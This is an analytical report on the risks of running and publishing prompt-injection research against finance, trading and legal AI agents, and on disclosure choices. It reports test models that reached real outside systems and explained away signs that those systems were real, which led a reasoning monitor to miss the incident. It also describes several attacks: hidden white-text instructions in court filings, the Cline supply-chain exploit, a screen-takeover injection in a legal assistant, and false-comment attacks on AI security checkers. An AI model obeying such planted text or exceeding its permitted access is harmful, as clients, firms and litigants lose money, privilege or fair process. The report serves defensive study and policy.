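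During the runs, researchers can log each network connection leaving the environment and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them. Unusual traffic alerted AISI. Unlike transcripts, network logs don't depend on the model's account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the malicious program, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

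Transcripts are still worth searching, but a search can also miss incidents. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which a model then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation therefore does not contain it, and could make an accident worse by giving the agent an excuse to continue. It is safer to tell the agent which systems it may access and to block access to the rest.

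Outside reviewers can check researchers' claims about their own tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has an agreement with Anthropic that gives it access to transcripts and staff. It also worked with Redwood Research to investigate OpenAI's agents. Academic teams could rarely arrange anything so elaborate, but they could ask a colleague outside the project to test the sandbox's boundary and read the logs.

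There are good reasons not to rely on the tester alone. In the week Meta's case became public, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had been affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Yet it later told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified all relevant developers in late July. The Record also pointed out that Irregular's own account of the failures gives no total. Irregular argues that the public disclosures all refer to one underlying issue and so aren't "materially separate incidents", but the models entered the systems of different companies.

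A containment claim should reflect what the researchers checked. METR (2026), for example, reported that an "initial scan" of its own evaluations had found no evidence so far of agents hacking third parties. This is a weaker claim than "all experiments were sandboxed", but it is more informative because readers learn that METR searched for such cases and hadn't finished searching.

Stop conditions are rules set in advance for when to halt the runs. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The invoice researchers could use a stricter rule and stop every run if the software contacts any address except the model provider's. When two organisations share a test, they also need to agree who watches it and who can stop it. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular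 hadn't been fully aligned on procedures and safeguards.

In a letter on the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for US federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose failures in tests of the most advanced models. Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. This makes its tests somewhat less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. A benchmark of office work with invented invoices would usually lose much less realism by going offline.

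### Costs that don't need a breakout

A study can affect outsiders even if its sandbox isn't breached, for example when synthetic records match real people or firms. Irregular says it normally checks that its invented company names are unused, but in this case it missed a little-known real domain. It now wants to repeat the check before each run because people register new domains all the time.

If an invented supplier in the invoice study shared a real firm's name, the match would do no harm during the runs, since the tools can't contact anyone. But a published transcript could later make the real firm look like a fraudster. Researchers who ask a language model to invent suppliers should be especially careful, because it may reproduce names it has seen. They can search for each name before publication and use web addresses ending in ".example", which internet standards reserve so that no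 real firm can register one.

The experiment can also create work for the model's provider. A benchmark with 180 attacks and 12 models, like APEX-Harm, needs 2,160 runs, and each run can involve many calls to a model. The provider's security staff could mistake this for a fraud campaign. Irregular has had a similar problem with its own logs, in which existing monitoring tools flag most of the models' legitimate test attacks as harmful. Researchers can save the provider an investigation by telling it about the study beforehand and running everything from one labelled account. If the tests use live services, somebody may also have to remove what the agents leave there, as AISI and GitHub had to.

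Finally, people have to read the material. Chen and colleagues had people review the attacks in DTap, and checking containment adds more reading. AISI's experts went through transcripts by hand as well as with automated scans, and Irregular is expanding its manual review. Fake invoices are unlikely to upset anyone, but a test of a law firm's agent might include threats, blackmail or detailed accounts of abuse, and reading hundreds of those could upset reviewers. Researchers can warn reviewers in advance, let them skip items and limit how long they spend on them. If the study also collects data about the reviewers themselves, such as how often a planted note deceives them, they may count as human subjects, which would give an ethics board a reason to examine the study even if the attack on the agent did not.

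## Who can be harmed once an attack is published?

A published attack can harm people who had nothing to do with the study, such as a firm whose agent pays a fraudster or a client whose lawyer's software leaks a file. There appears to be no public report of criminals using a published attack on a finance or law agent, and the closest known case involves a coding tool. But lawyers and litigants have already hidden instructions to AI in real court filings, and a security company has shown that the same technique worked on a popular legal product.

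### From the paper to a victim

If the invoice researchers publish their planted note in full, a fraudster still has to complete four steps before a stranger loses money because of it.

The fraudster must first adapt the note to another firm, and probably to another model. Saban's tests in a web browser and on coding tasks showed that how hard this is depends heavily on the type of work.

Next, the fraudster needs a deployed agent with the same weakness. A supplier usually can't tell whether software or a clerk opens its invoices. Popular products make the search easier, because one flaw may affect every customer. Wang and Saxena, for example, cite more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts at the US brokerage Robinhood by September 2026, though that figure doesn't show how many share a weakness.

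Getting the note in front of the agent is often the easiest step, since firms want suppliers to send invoices. Finally, the fraudster has to receive the money before an approver, a bank or a software limit stops the payment. The 5% loss rate calculated earlier for the joinery firm covers only what happens once the note is in the folder, so a given reader of the paper has a lower chance of succeeding.

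Even if a theft succeeded, that wouldn't prove the paper caused it, because the fraudster might have written a similar note anyway. The harm a paper adds is how much more fraud happens than would have happened without it. Putting white text on a white page takes no skill, so publishing that trick may add almost no fraud. Publishing a payload that researchers had optimised against a particular commercial model could add much more.

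### The closest case of reuse

In February 2026, somebody exploited a published flaw in Cline, an AI coding tool. Cline used an agent to sort problem reports on GitHub. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that the agent had broad permissions and that any GitHub user could submit a report. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had found that a malicious report could turn the agent against Cline's own release process.

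Khan disclosed the flaw publicly on 9 February. Eight days later, an unknown attacker used it to release an unauthorised version of Cline, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). For about eight hours, anyone who updated Cline also got a second AI agent, OpenClaw, without asking for it.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, reports that the attacker had found Khan's proof of concept, a working and publicly visible demonstration of the flaw, before his announcement. If this is right, the attacker learned from the demonstration and didn't need the write-up, even though the timing suggests that the announcement caused the attack. Cline had also known about the flaw since 1 January, so a quicker fix could have prevented the attack whatever Khan published.

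The damage was small. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) states that the release contained one unauthorised change, the command that installed OpenClaw, and that "No malicious code was delivered". The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who also rated the overall impact as low, partly because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. But the attacker could have used the same access to deliver something much worse.

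Khan had studied the real set-up of one product, so the attacker didn't have to find a target or adapt his demonstration. Someone who reads about a sandboxed attack on an invented accounts office would still have to do both. The Cline case is therefore good evidence that attackers watch what researchers make public, but weaker evidence about the risk of publishing sandboxed studies.

Some evidence also suggests that attackers have made little use of published work. Google looked for prompt injections on public websites and found a few, mostly crude, that aimed to steal data. It saw no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale". SecurityWeek reports that some of the injections Google found contained instructions for an AI to email out login details or delete every file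 on the user's machine, though Google's researchers thought the deletions were unlikely to succeed.

A search of websites can't find the malicious invoices or contracts that a professional agent might read, however. infosecge's *Indirect Prompt Injection Goes Live-Fire*, an anonymous blog post, reports that the security company Forcepoint has catalogued ten injections from live web content, and that attacks now include some aimed at PayPal payments. An instruction on a web page shows that someone attempted an attack but doesn't show that it caused a loss, though public reports may miss some losses.

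### Payments, trades and shared mistakes

Researchers have shown agents making unauthorised transfers only in simulations. If this happened at a real firm, the chance of recovering the money would depend largely on how quickly somebody noticed the transfer, which could take a while if the agent had also done its assigned work correctly. The bank may argue that the firm authorised the payment by giving the agent access to the account.

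A trade is also difficult to undo because the buyer has usually done nothing wrong, so an investor whose agent sold on a false report can't simply demand the shares back. Even if the price recovers an hour later, the investor has still sold at the lower price. The Emulex hoax of 2000 proved that false news can cost people money, but no one has yet proved outside simulations that an attacker can cause such losses through AI agents.

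The loss could spread further if agents tend to make the same mistakes. One fake headline can reach thousands of agents at once, while a fraudster has to send a planted note to each firm separately. If the agents' mistakes are independent, some will sell while others ignore the story. But Wang and Saxena cite evidence that models' mistakes are correlated, including a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

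A standard formula shows why adding more agents would barely help. If the errors of any two forecasters have the same correlation *r*, then *n* forecasters are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, the correlation between them is about 0.68, and a hundred would be equivalent to only about 1.5. A market with a hundred such agents might look diverse but react to a fake headline almost like a market with one or two. This is an illustration, since real trading agents have different instructions and holdings, and Barton and colleagues' agents often bought and sold the same token within minutes of each other.

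Regulators and legislators have started to take the risk seriously. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks had no way to shut down an AI model in an emergency or no procedure for reporting its failures. Missing controls would make a crash worse, but neither the warning nor the survey is evidence that an attack on agents has caused one.

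### Why lawyers can't keep the attacker out

Lawyers have to read what the other side sends them. In a lawsuit, each party serves documents on its opponent, and in a negotiation, the other party often drafts the contract. An attacker therefore doesn't need to break in or impersonate anyone to get text into a lawyer's software. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) point out in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* that in contract review, the untrusted text is what the software has to analyse.

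A supplier could hide an instruction in a contract that makes an AI reviewer report a service quality guarantee the contract doesn't contain. If the customer's lawyer relies on the AI's answer, the customer could sign and discover only when the service fails that it has no remedy. Heimann and colleagues found few documented examples of injections in real contracts, so this harm is mostly a projection for now.

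Confidentiality is at risk if the agent can also send files or write to shared folders. In *Prompt injection*, an article from the South African law firm ENS, Sheehan and Solwa (2026) warn that an attacker could extract deal terms or settlement figures and use them for insider trading. The agents in APEX-Harm leaked confidential material, but the clients were invented.

Legal privilege could be even harder to restore. Privilege lets clients keep their lawyers' advice from an opponent, so lawyers check for privileged documents before they hand over files in a lawsuit. If an agent did this check, an injection that made it miss some of those documents could give the opponent the client's legal strategy. Sheehan and Solwa warn that the client might then lose privilege over the whole subject. A court could order the opponent to return the documents, but the opponent would still know the strategy.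 This harm is also a projection, as Sheehan and Solwa cite no case in which it happened.

### Hidden text in court filings

Some litigants have already tried prompt injection on real courts. In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut, added tiny white text to a motion, instructing any AI that read the motion to agree with it. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that somebody working for the court noticed unusual white space in the filings.

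Elliott's hidden prompt injection failed because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, and the judge rejected the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. The judge still punished Elliott, who had continued to hide messages after a warning, by requiring him to file on paper, in person.

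National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It* reports that the judge acknowledged using AI-assisted tools to prepare his decision, while checking the work himself. He also recognised that the opposing lawyers might use AI to read filings. When the news site 404 Media, which covered the case, gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, ChatGPT produced one against Elliott. Its later output stated that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it, according to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*. This was an informal check of one product, so it is weak evidence about the tools that lawyers use.

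Elliott called his hidden text an "audit". He argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would find the text, and if it did use one, the AI would read the text and so confirm its use. He left out the possibility that the AI would obey the text, which would have helped him win. A researcher who tests an invented court in a sandbox has a much better claim to be doing an audit, because no real opponent can lose.

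The best-known Brazilian case came two months earlier, in Parauapebas, Pará. Two lawyers for a tractor operator suing his employer hid white text in his claim. The text instructed any AI to contest the claim only superficially and not to challenge the documents. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports that the judge concluded the lawyers were targeting AI used by either the employer's lawyers or the court. Galileu, the AI system that Brazil's labour courts use, raised an alert and blocked the text.

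The lawyers denied trying to influence the judge. They said they had aimed the text at the employer's written defence, to protect their client from AI, according to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*. This excuse describes the attack that a law firm should worry about most, in which one side sabotages the other side's agent through a document it is entitled to send. But the employer never filed a defence, according to an article published by OAB-MT, a Brazilian bar association, so the hidden text would have had no defence to weaken even if Galileu had missed it.

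The judge fined the lawyers R$84,250.08 (about US$16,000), which is 10% of the value of the claim. The maximum was 20%. *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that the money goes to the federal government and that the judge noted the text had caused no concrete harm to the proceedings. The local bar also suspended both lawyers for 30 days. They said they would appeal.

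Similar cases have followed:

- In Bahia, the regional labour court, TRT-5, found text telling an AI to grant everything in an appeal. Galileu had flagged it, and staff confirmed it by copying the page into a word processor. The court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim plus R$30,000.
- In Paraíba, a judge imposed fines of R$32,800 on a lawyer, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).
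- Brazil's Supreme Court considered its first case in September 2026. The lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish", as Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports.

The lawyer in Bahia dated his appeal 6 May, six days before the Parauapebas ruling, so news of that ruling can't have given him the idea. Evidently, at least some people find the technique without a well-known example.

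These failures may make courts look safer than they are, because an attempt usually becomes public only if somebody catches it. A systematic search gives a better idea of how common attempts are. Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça, its highest court for most non-constitutional matters, scanned almost 6 million court documents. Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* reports that the scan flagged 116 and that staff had confirmed hidden commands in 40 of them, or about one in every 150,000 documents scanned. However, a scan can find only the kinds of hidden text it recognises. The court had earlier said that its AI system blocks such commands, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026).

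### The same weakness in a real product

In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor used a test of Vincent AI, vLex's research assistant for lawyers, to show that hidden text could do more than bias a summary. vLex's platform serves more than 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments.

In PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, the researchers hid white text in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. When a user uploaded the document and asked for the direct quotations, Vincent repeated the hidden one, which contained web code. The user's browser ran this code as part of Vincent's page, which covered the chat with a fake login screen. Anything the user typed there went to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

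Two separate weaknesses made this possible. The model couldn't distinguish the planted quotation from a genuine one, which is difficult to fix because its task was to copy quotations. The product then displayed the answer as live web content, which is a more familiar software mistake. If the product had shown plain text, the lawyer would have seen a strange quotation instead of a login screen.

PromptArmor also got scripts to run in the user's browser. Because Vincent saved its chats, a script could run again whenever the user reopened the chat containing it. PromptArmor warned that attackers could have used this to take over a lawyer's session and read client files, but it didn't demonstrate that. It also found no way to run code on vLex's servers or to move from one customer's data to another's. It reported no real victims, and vLex had fixed the flaw before publication.

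In *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, Lee and Wood (2026) compare Vincent with the Connecticut and Parauapebas cases. They argue that the danger depends on whether anything checks a document before the model reads it, and on what the software can do with the model's answer. By this measure, Vincent was the most dangerous of the three. A lawyer could have triggered the attack just by uploading a document found online, and the attacker could have stolen a password.

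### Who loses, and can they fix anything?

The people who would lose most from these attacks often can't fix the software. The table gives the strongest evidence so far for each harm.

| Harm | Who loses | Evidence | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a fraudster | The firm, unless it recovers the money | Simulations; reported attempts online | Require approval; limit the agent's permissions |
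| Trade on false news | The investor | Simulated agents; real hoaxes that fooled people | Set a trading limit, if the product offers one |
| Crash among similar agents | Anyone who has to sell at the low price | Simulations | Almost nothing |
| Stolen login to a legal tool | The law firm and its clients | Test on a real product | The firm can restrict uploads; clients can't |
| Missed contract term | The client who signs | Projection | Have a person read the contract |
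| Lost privilege | The client | Projection | Almost nothing |
| Manipulated ruling or defence | The opposing party | Real attempts, no known success | Check filings for hidden text |

A large bank could test its agent and demand changes from the vendor, but a three-person law firm probably has no security staff and can't change how a product displays text. Its clients may not know that the firm uses an agent.

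PromptArmor advised vLex's customers to restrict who could see collections of untrusted documents and to stop staff uploading files from unverified sources on the internet. This is sensible for an article found online, but a lawyer has to read the opponent's evidence even if it might contain an injection. The firm can open such files outside the agent, but then the agent can't help review them.

An attacker's own client can also be harmed. In the Bahia case, the judge who led the appeal wanted to fine the worker as well as his lawyer. The other two judges disagreed because the worker had played no part in the attempt, and the court later awarded him overtime pay. One more vote for the fine would have made him pay for something he probably couldn't have detected.

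### When the publication misleads

Papers can also cause harm without helping an attacker, for example by making a defence look better than it is. Heimann and colleagues tested eleven guards, small programs that scan text for prompt injections, on legal contracts. One guard wrongly flagged 92% of 683 commercial contracts that contained no planted attack. Another flagged none of them, but it was hardly better than chance at distinguishing contracts with planted instructions from the originals. A law firm that installed the second guard because it did well on ordinary chat messages would see no warnings and assume it was safe.

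Larger models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 perfectly separated the attacked contracts from the originals in the main test when it was told to look for text that improperly directed the review. Heimann and colleagues work for Ivo AI, a legal AI company, so they may benefit if law firms distrust general-purpose guards. They released their benchmark, so others can check the result.

False alarms can hurt innocent people. A contract may contain a harmless instruction for AI reviewers, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, flagged more than 80% of such instructions in the study. If Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça had published all 116 of its automatic flags before anyone checked them, it could have falsely accused lawyers.

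Published code can also give false reassurance. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven trading-agent projects and found that four lacked a component described in the project's own paper or documentation. Someone who chose one of those four for its risk controls could unknowingly trade without them.

Reports that misidentify the cause of an attack can lead firms to buy the wrong defence. Sheehan and Solwa present a break-in at a consulting firm's AI platform as an example of prompt injection, but they describe an attacker exploiting flaws in the platform's interfaces and database queries. A filter for hidden instructions would probably not have stopped the break-in, but ordinary security testing might have.

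Vendors can also lose customers unfairly. PromptArmor stated near the top of its article that it hadn't breached vLex's servers and that vLex had already made changes, but a reader who saw only the words "screen takeover attack" would learn neither fact. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, so alarming headlines may help its business. Sandboxed studies that rank models can create the same problem. Yang and colleagues' success rates partly reflect unequal reasoning settings, so a bank that relied on them alone to choose a supplier could reject a model because of a setting the bank would never use.

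## How much of an attack should be published?

Researchers should usually publish that an attack works, why it works, and any defence they have tested. They should first send the working payload, and any program tuned to produce more like it, to people who can fix the weakness. Holding this material back makes the result harder to check and gives only partial protection, because a capable language model can often write a new payload from a good description.

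### What supporters of openness argue

Computer security researchers were arguing about how much of an attack to publish long before language models existed. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted thousands of machines in 1988, Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre called CERT/CC to collect reports of software flaws. It usually kept the reports private until the vendor had a fix. Many researchers thought this gave vendors no reason to hurry, and from 1993 they posted flaws to a public mailing list, Bugtraq, often with code that exploited them. This became known as full disclosure. Much of the field later accepted a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

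Researchers who attack language models now make much the same arguments for openness. They argue, for example, that defenders can't prepare for an attack they have never heard of, and sometimes need the attack text too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends the public release of a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, partly because developers can use them to train safer models. But developers can also receive such material privately, and the researchers shared theirs with leading AI companies before publishing. Private sharing works less well for the many small firms that build products on those companies' models, because researchers may not know which firms to contact.

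Openness also lets others check a claim. Wang and Saxena learned only from a second test that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wasn't immune to false news. If they hadn't run it, an outsider would have needed their material to find the problem. This is a good reason to give the material to someone outside the team, though not necessarily to everyone.

Publication can also press a slow vendor to act, because a public attack is harder to ignore. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak that researchers reported to Anthropic in April 2026 and again in May. They "received no meaningful feedback", although one of the company's researchers answered a direct email. But pressure helps only if the vendor can fix the flaw before someone uses the attack, and in Cline's case an attacker struck eight days after the announcement.

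The most common argument for publishing the details of an attack is that attackers already know them. *The Trojan Example* (2025) argues that keeping its jailbreak obscure "favors adversaries", who probably use similar tricks already. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of published attacks, similarly argues that an adversary willing to read several dozen papers could assemble the same information. Both arguments apply best to skilled attackers. Many fraudsters won't read several dozen papers, and the prompt injections that Google found on public websites were mostly crude, even though better ones had been published.

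### Why publishing AI attacks may favour attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had taken their views on openness from software security. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe saw no reason to assume the same of AI research.

Their framework compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication therefore helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. A fraudster who already sends fake invoices and can use a chatbot might fit this description. The help to defenders depends on whether publication brings more people to work on a solution,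 whether a good solution exists, and how easily it spreads.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that researchers should consider whether attackers would discover an attack without the research community's help, not whether somebody else would publish it anyway. If every team publishes because it expects another team to, the field can give away an attack that attackers would not have found, and no team will feel responsible. The claim that a new jailbreak adds little because so many are already public has the same flaw, since researchers published most of those too.

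Software is comparatively easy to repair because a vendor can often send one patch to every customer. No patch can stop people from being deceived by a convincing fake. AI agents fall between these two cases. vLex could change how its legal assistant displayed answers, but it had no similarly simple way to stop the model from relying on a planted quotation.

Two papers from 2026, both called *ALIBI*, show how incomplete a repair can be. In one, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) attacked language models that examine suspicious programs by adding a false cover story to malicious files. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated 29 of 35 files as harmless. When they instructed the model to treat claims inside a file as unverified, it still rated 15 as harmless.

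Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in the other *ALIBI*, used false comments in computer code to persuade AI security checkers that a real flaw was safe. Instructing the checkers to distrust comments hardly helped against an attacker who kept revising them, as the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on three of the four checkers. A separate model that removed unverifiable comments beforehand worked much better, letting through fewer than 3% of the strongest ones. (The attacker had no chance to adapt to that defence, so its real failure rate may be higher.)

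Publishing less also keeps attacks away from people with little skill. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) withholds its finished attack prompts because using them "requires no technical skill or compute".

A slow or incomplete fix is a stronger reason to withhold the payload than to keep the whole finding secret. If the joinery firm knows that planted notes fool its accounts agent, it can stop the agent from paying new suppliers without waiting for the model's developer. The lack of a complete fix can therefore be a reason to publish the weakness sooner but withhold the payload for longer.

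### When does publication reduce losses?

A simple model can show which of these considerations matters most. Suppose fraudsters make *a* attacks a month on agents that handle accounts, like the joinery firm's. A share *s* of the attacks succeeds, and each success costs *L*. A fix would reduce the share to *s′*.

If the researchers publish, the fix arrives after *T* months. Until then, publication raises the number of attacks by a fraction *u*, so *u* = 1 means twice as many. If the researchers don't publish, the fix arrives *D* months later than it otherwise would. Over the whole period of *T* + *D* months, the losses are:

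- without publication: *aLs*(*T* + *D*)
- with publication: *a*(1 + *u*)*LsT* + *aLs′D*

Subtracting the second from the first gives the benefit of publishing:

net benefit = *aL*[(*s* − *s′*)*D* − *usT*]

The first term in the brackets is the fraud that an earlier fix prevents, and the second is the extra fraud before the fix arrives. The table uses invented values: 100 attacks a month, $5,000 per successful attack, a 30% success rate before the fix, a fix that comes six months earlier, and twice as many attacks until it arrives.

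| Situation | Success rate after the fix (*s′*) | Months from publication to fix (*T*) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix works and takes two months | 10% | 2 | +$300,000 |
| The fix is useless | 30% | 2 | −$300,000 |
| The fix is in place before publication | 10% | 0 | +$600,000 |

In the first row, publication would stop being worthwhile if the fix took more than four months, or if publication tripled the number of attacks instead of doubling it. The quality of the fix matters just as much. With Choi and colleagues' results for *s* and *s′*, and attacks again doubling for two months, the fix would have to arrive more than four months earlier than it otherwise would to make up for the extra attacks.

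The $600,000 saving in the last row comes from whatever made the vendor put the fix in place before publication, which was probably a private report. Publication contributes to it only if the vendor hurried because it knew a paper was coming.

The model's results also depend on the extra attackers giving up once the fix arrives. If they carry on for the remaining six months, they cost another $300,000 in the first row, which cancels the benefit. With a useless fix, continued attacks would increase the net loss from $300,000 to $1.2 million.

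The formula has no term for whether the experiment was harmless. The net benefit is the same whether the planted note was tested on an invented joinery firm or a real one, provided the attack, the fix and the fraudsters' response are the same. The sandbox matters only because it provides estimates, such as the success rate *s*, which may be quite different at real firms.

### What the model leaves out

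The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. In the first row, publication leads to 60 extra frauds before the fix and prevents 120 afterwards. The 60 victims may be small firms that install updates late, while the 120 that benefit may include large companies that could have absorbed the loss. Someone who takes a rights-based view could object that researchers have no right to expose those 60 firms to fraud for others' benefit without the firms' consent. Someone else could reply that withholding the attack leaves the other 120 exposed without their consent.

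Some harms cannot be measured in money. A client who loses legal privilege may never recover it, and a leaked medical file cannot be made private again. The formula also omits the benefits of publication, such as helping other researchers build better agents or persuading a bank not to deploy an agent yet.

The biggest practical problem is that most of the model's inputs are unknown. Even the current number of attacks is a guess, and no study has measured how much a paper on finance or law agents increases it, so the model can't settle a real case. It is useful mainly for showing authors that they need to defend a claim about how soon a fix will come, how well it will work, and who will use the attack first.

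### The options for release

Researchers can choose how much to release and when. The choices affect different parts of the model, and researchers can combine them.

| Option | What it does in the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full code | Helps others find fixes, but allows the most extra attacks | Anyone can aim it at a new target |
| Redacted payloads | Reduces attacks by people who can only copy | A skilled reader or a model can fill the gaps |
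| Gated access | Limits extra attacks while chosen people work on a fix | Someone has to decide who qualifies |
| Delay | Shortens the time between publication and the fix | Has no natural end if there is no fix |
| Aggregate results | Gives attackers least | Outsiders can't check the figures or test a defence |
| Defence published alongside | Brings the fix forward and may improve it | The defence may not work or may go unused |

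*TAO-Attack* (2026) is an example of full release. The researchers published the code for their jailbreak method "to ensure full reproducibility". Their ethics statement acknowledges dual use but doesn't explain why the benefit of releasing the code outweighs the risk.

Other teams release the program that generates attacks but not the attacks it generated. *All you need to break LLMs* takes this approach and promises unrestricted access to its code and trained models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also published the complete source code, settings and prompts of its attack generator, but withheld the full database of successful attack templates because it posed "a severe deployment risk". Withholding the templates stops people from copying them, but anyone who can run the program and pay for the model calls can produce new ones.

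Choi and colleagues, by contrast, described their class of attack and the principles behind it but withheld the exploit code, the malware samples and any "copy-ready payload generator". This gives better protection, because an attacker has to build the tool first. But the paper still explains how the parts of the cover story fit together and why some versions failed, which gives a skilled reader a good start on building one.

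Redactions vary in how much of an attack they leave intact. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) comes with a library of "desensitized" templates, which omit the specific harmful content but keep the structure that got each attack past the filters. The researchers had reported their findings to four AI developers in January 2026, and the disclosure process was still under way when they submitted the paper.

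*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) combines redaction with restricted access. Schwarz tested commercial models for 41 patterns in which they turn ambiguous text into plans or code, and divided the results into two archives. The public archive contains sanitised prompts, scoring rules and summary figures. Where a model produced something close to a working tool, he replaced details such as file locations with placeholders but kept the order of the steps. The restricted archive contains full transcripts, which he shares only with peer reviewers and affected providers.

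Schwarz also offers these recipients a cryptographic commitment to the restricted archive. This is a digital fingerprint, calculated from the files, that reveals nothing useful about their contents. An auditor who later receives the archive can recalculate the fingerprint, which would be different if even one character had changed. A match shows that the files haven't changed since Schwarz made the commitment, but it can't show that the transcripts were accurate or that the experiment was run well.

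*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in long conversations, withholds its exact prompts from the public but lets researchers request them. The study notified no vendor, on the grounds that the general techniques were already public. These decisions are hard to reconcile, because if the exact wording would help attackers enough to justify withholding it, vendors could probably have used it too.

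Delaying publication makes sense when a flaw will soon be fixed. The researchers who reported the cipher jailbreak to Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they were withholding their findings "for now" to give the companies time. They also described such flaws as "inherently complex to fix", which makes it hard to say when the delay should end. Their paper was public by September 2026, about five months after the first report. A fixed delay is easier to defend than one that lasts until the flaw is completely fixed, because a complete fix might never come.

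Publishing a defence with the attack is the most attractive option if the defence works. *AgentTrust* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) released a program that inspects an agent's actions before they happen. The program includes seven patterns of multi-step attack, which Yang concedes are a short catalogue of ways to abuse an agent. He judges publication "net positive" because all seven are already documented in MITRE ATT&CK, a public reference on attackers' methods, and because the detector helps defenders who can't afford a red team.

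Yang's first reason is convincing for these patterns, since he names the place where attackers could already find them. His second has less support so far. In his tests, switching off the multi-step detector did not change accuracy, because the detector looks for sequences and the test cases contained only single actions. Switching off another component, which decodes disguised commands, raised the share of attacks that the program missed on one benchmark from 6.4% to 15.7%. Authors who justify publishing an attack by the defence that comes with it should report what happens when the relevant part of that defence is switched off.

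A defence is especially valuable if deployers can install it themselves. In the invoice study, a rule outside the model could block every payment to an account that isn't on the approved list. A firm could adopt the rule on the day the paper appears, without waiting for the model's developer. If every firm did so and the rule stopped every attack, the net benefit under the earlier assumptions would be $900,000. Outdated supplier lists and firms that never read the paper would reduce that benefit.

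### Can a model rebuild what the authors removed?

Redacting an attack works best when its exact words are hard to reproduce, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru's results suggest that they often aren't. One fixed comment fooled the four security checkers in only 2.6% to 17.3% of cases. When a language model wrote comments for each case and revised them using the checker's explanations, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on every checker. Hiding the fixed comment would have protected almost nobody, because revising the comments mattered far more than any particular wording.

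Automated methods also work on agents. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) report in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* that models generated successful attacks on simulated agents in 63.2% of cases overall.

But these systems depend on feedback. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker could question the checker repeatedly and read its reasoning. A fraudster who sends one invoice to a firm may never learn whether an agent read it, and a second strange invoice could alert the staff. The fraudster would need a stand-in to practise on, like the one Chen and colleagues used to tune the attacks in DTap. A released sandbox can serve this purpose because it contains a working agent and a program that reports whether the money moved, both of which an automated attacker needs to improve a weak note.

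Some evidence suggests that descriptions alone aren't enough to reproduce an attack. Saban's handwritten versions of published attacks all failed in a web browser, and the public exploits that Wang and colleagues rebuilt from reports rarely worked on current models. But newer models resist many older attacks, so these failures don't show how well redaction would protect a model that is still vulnerable.

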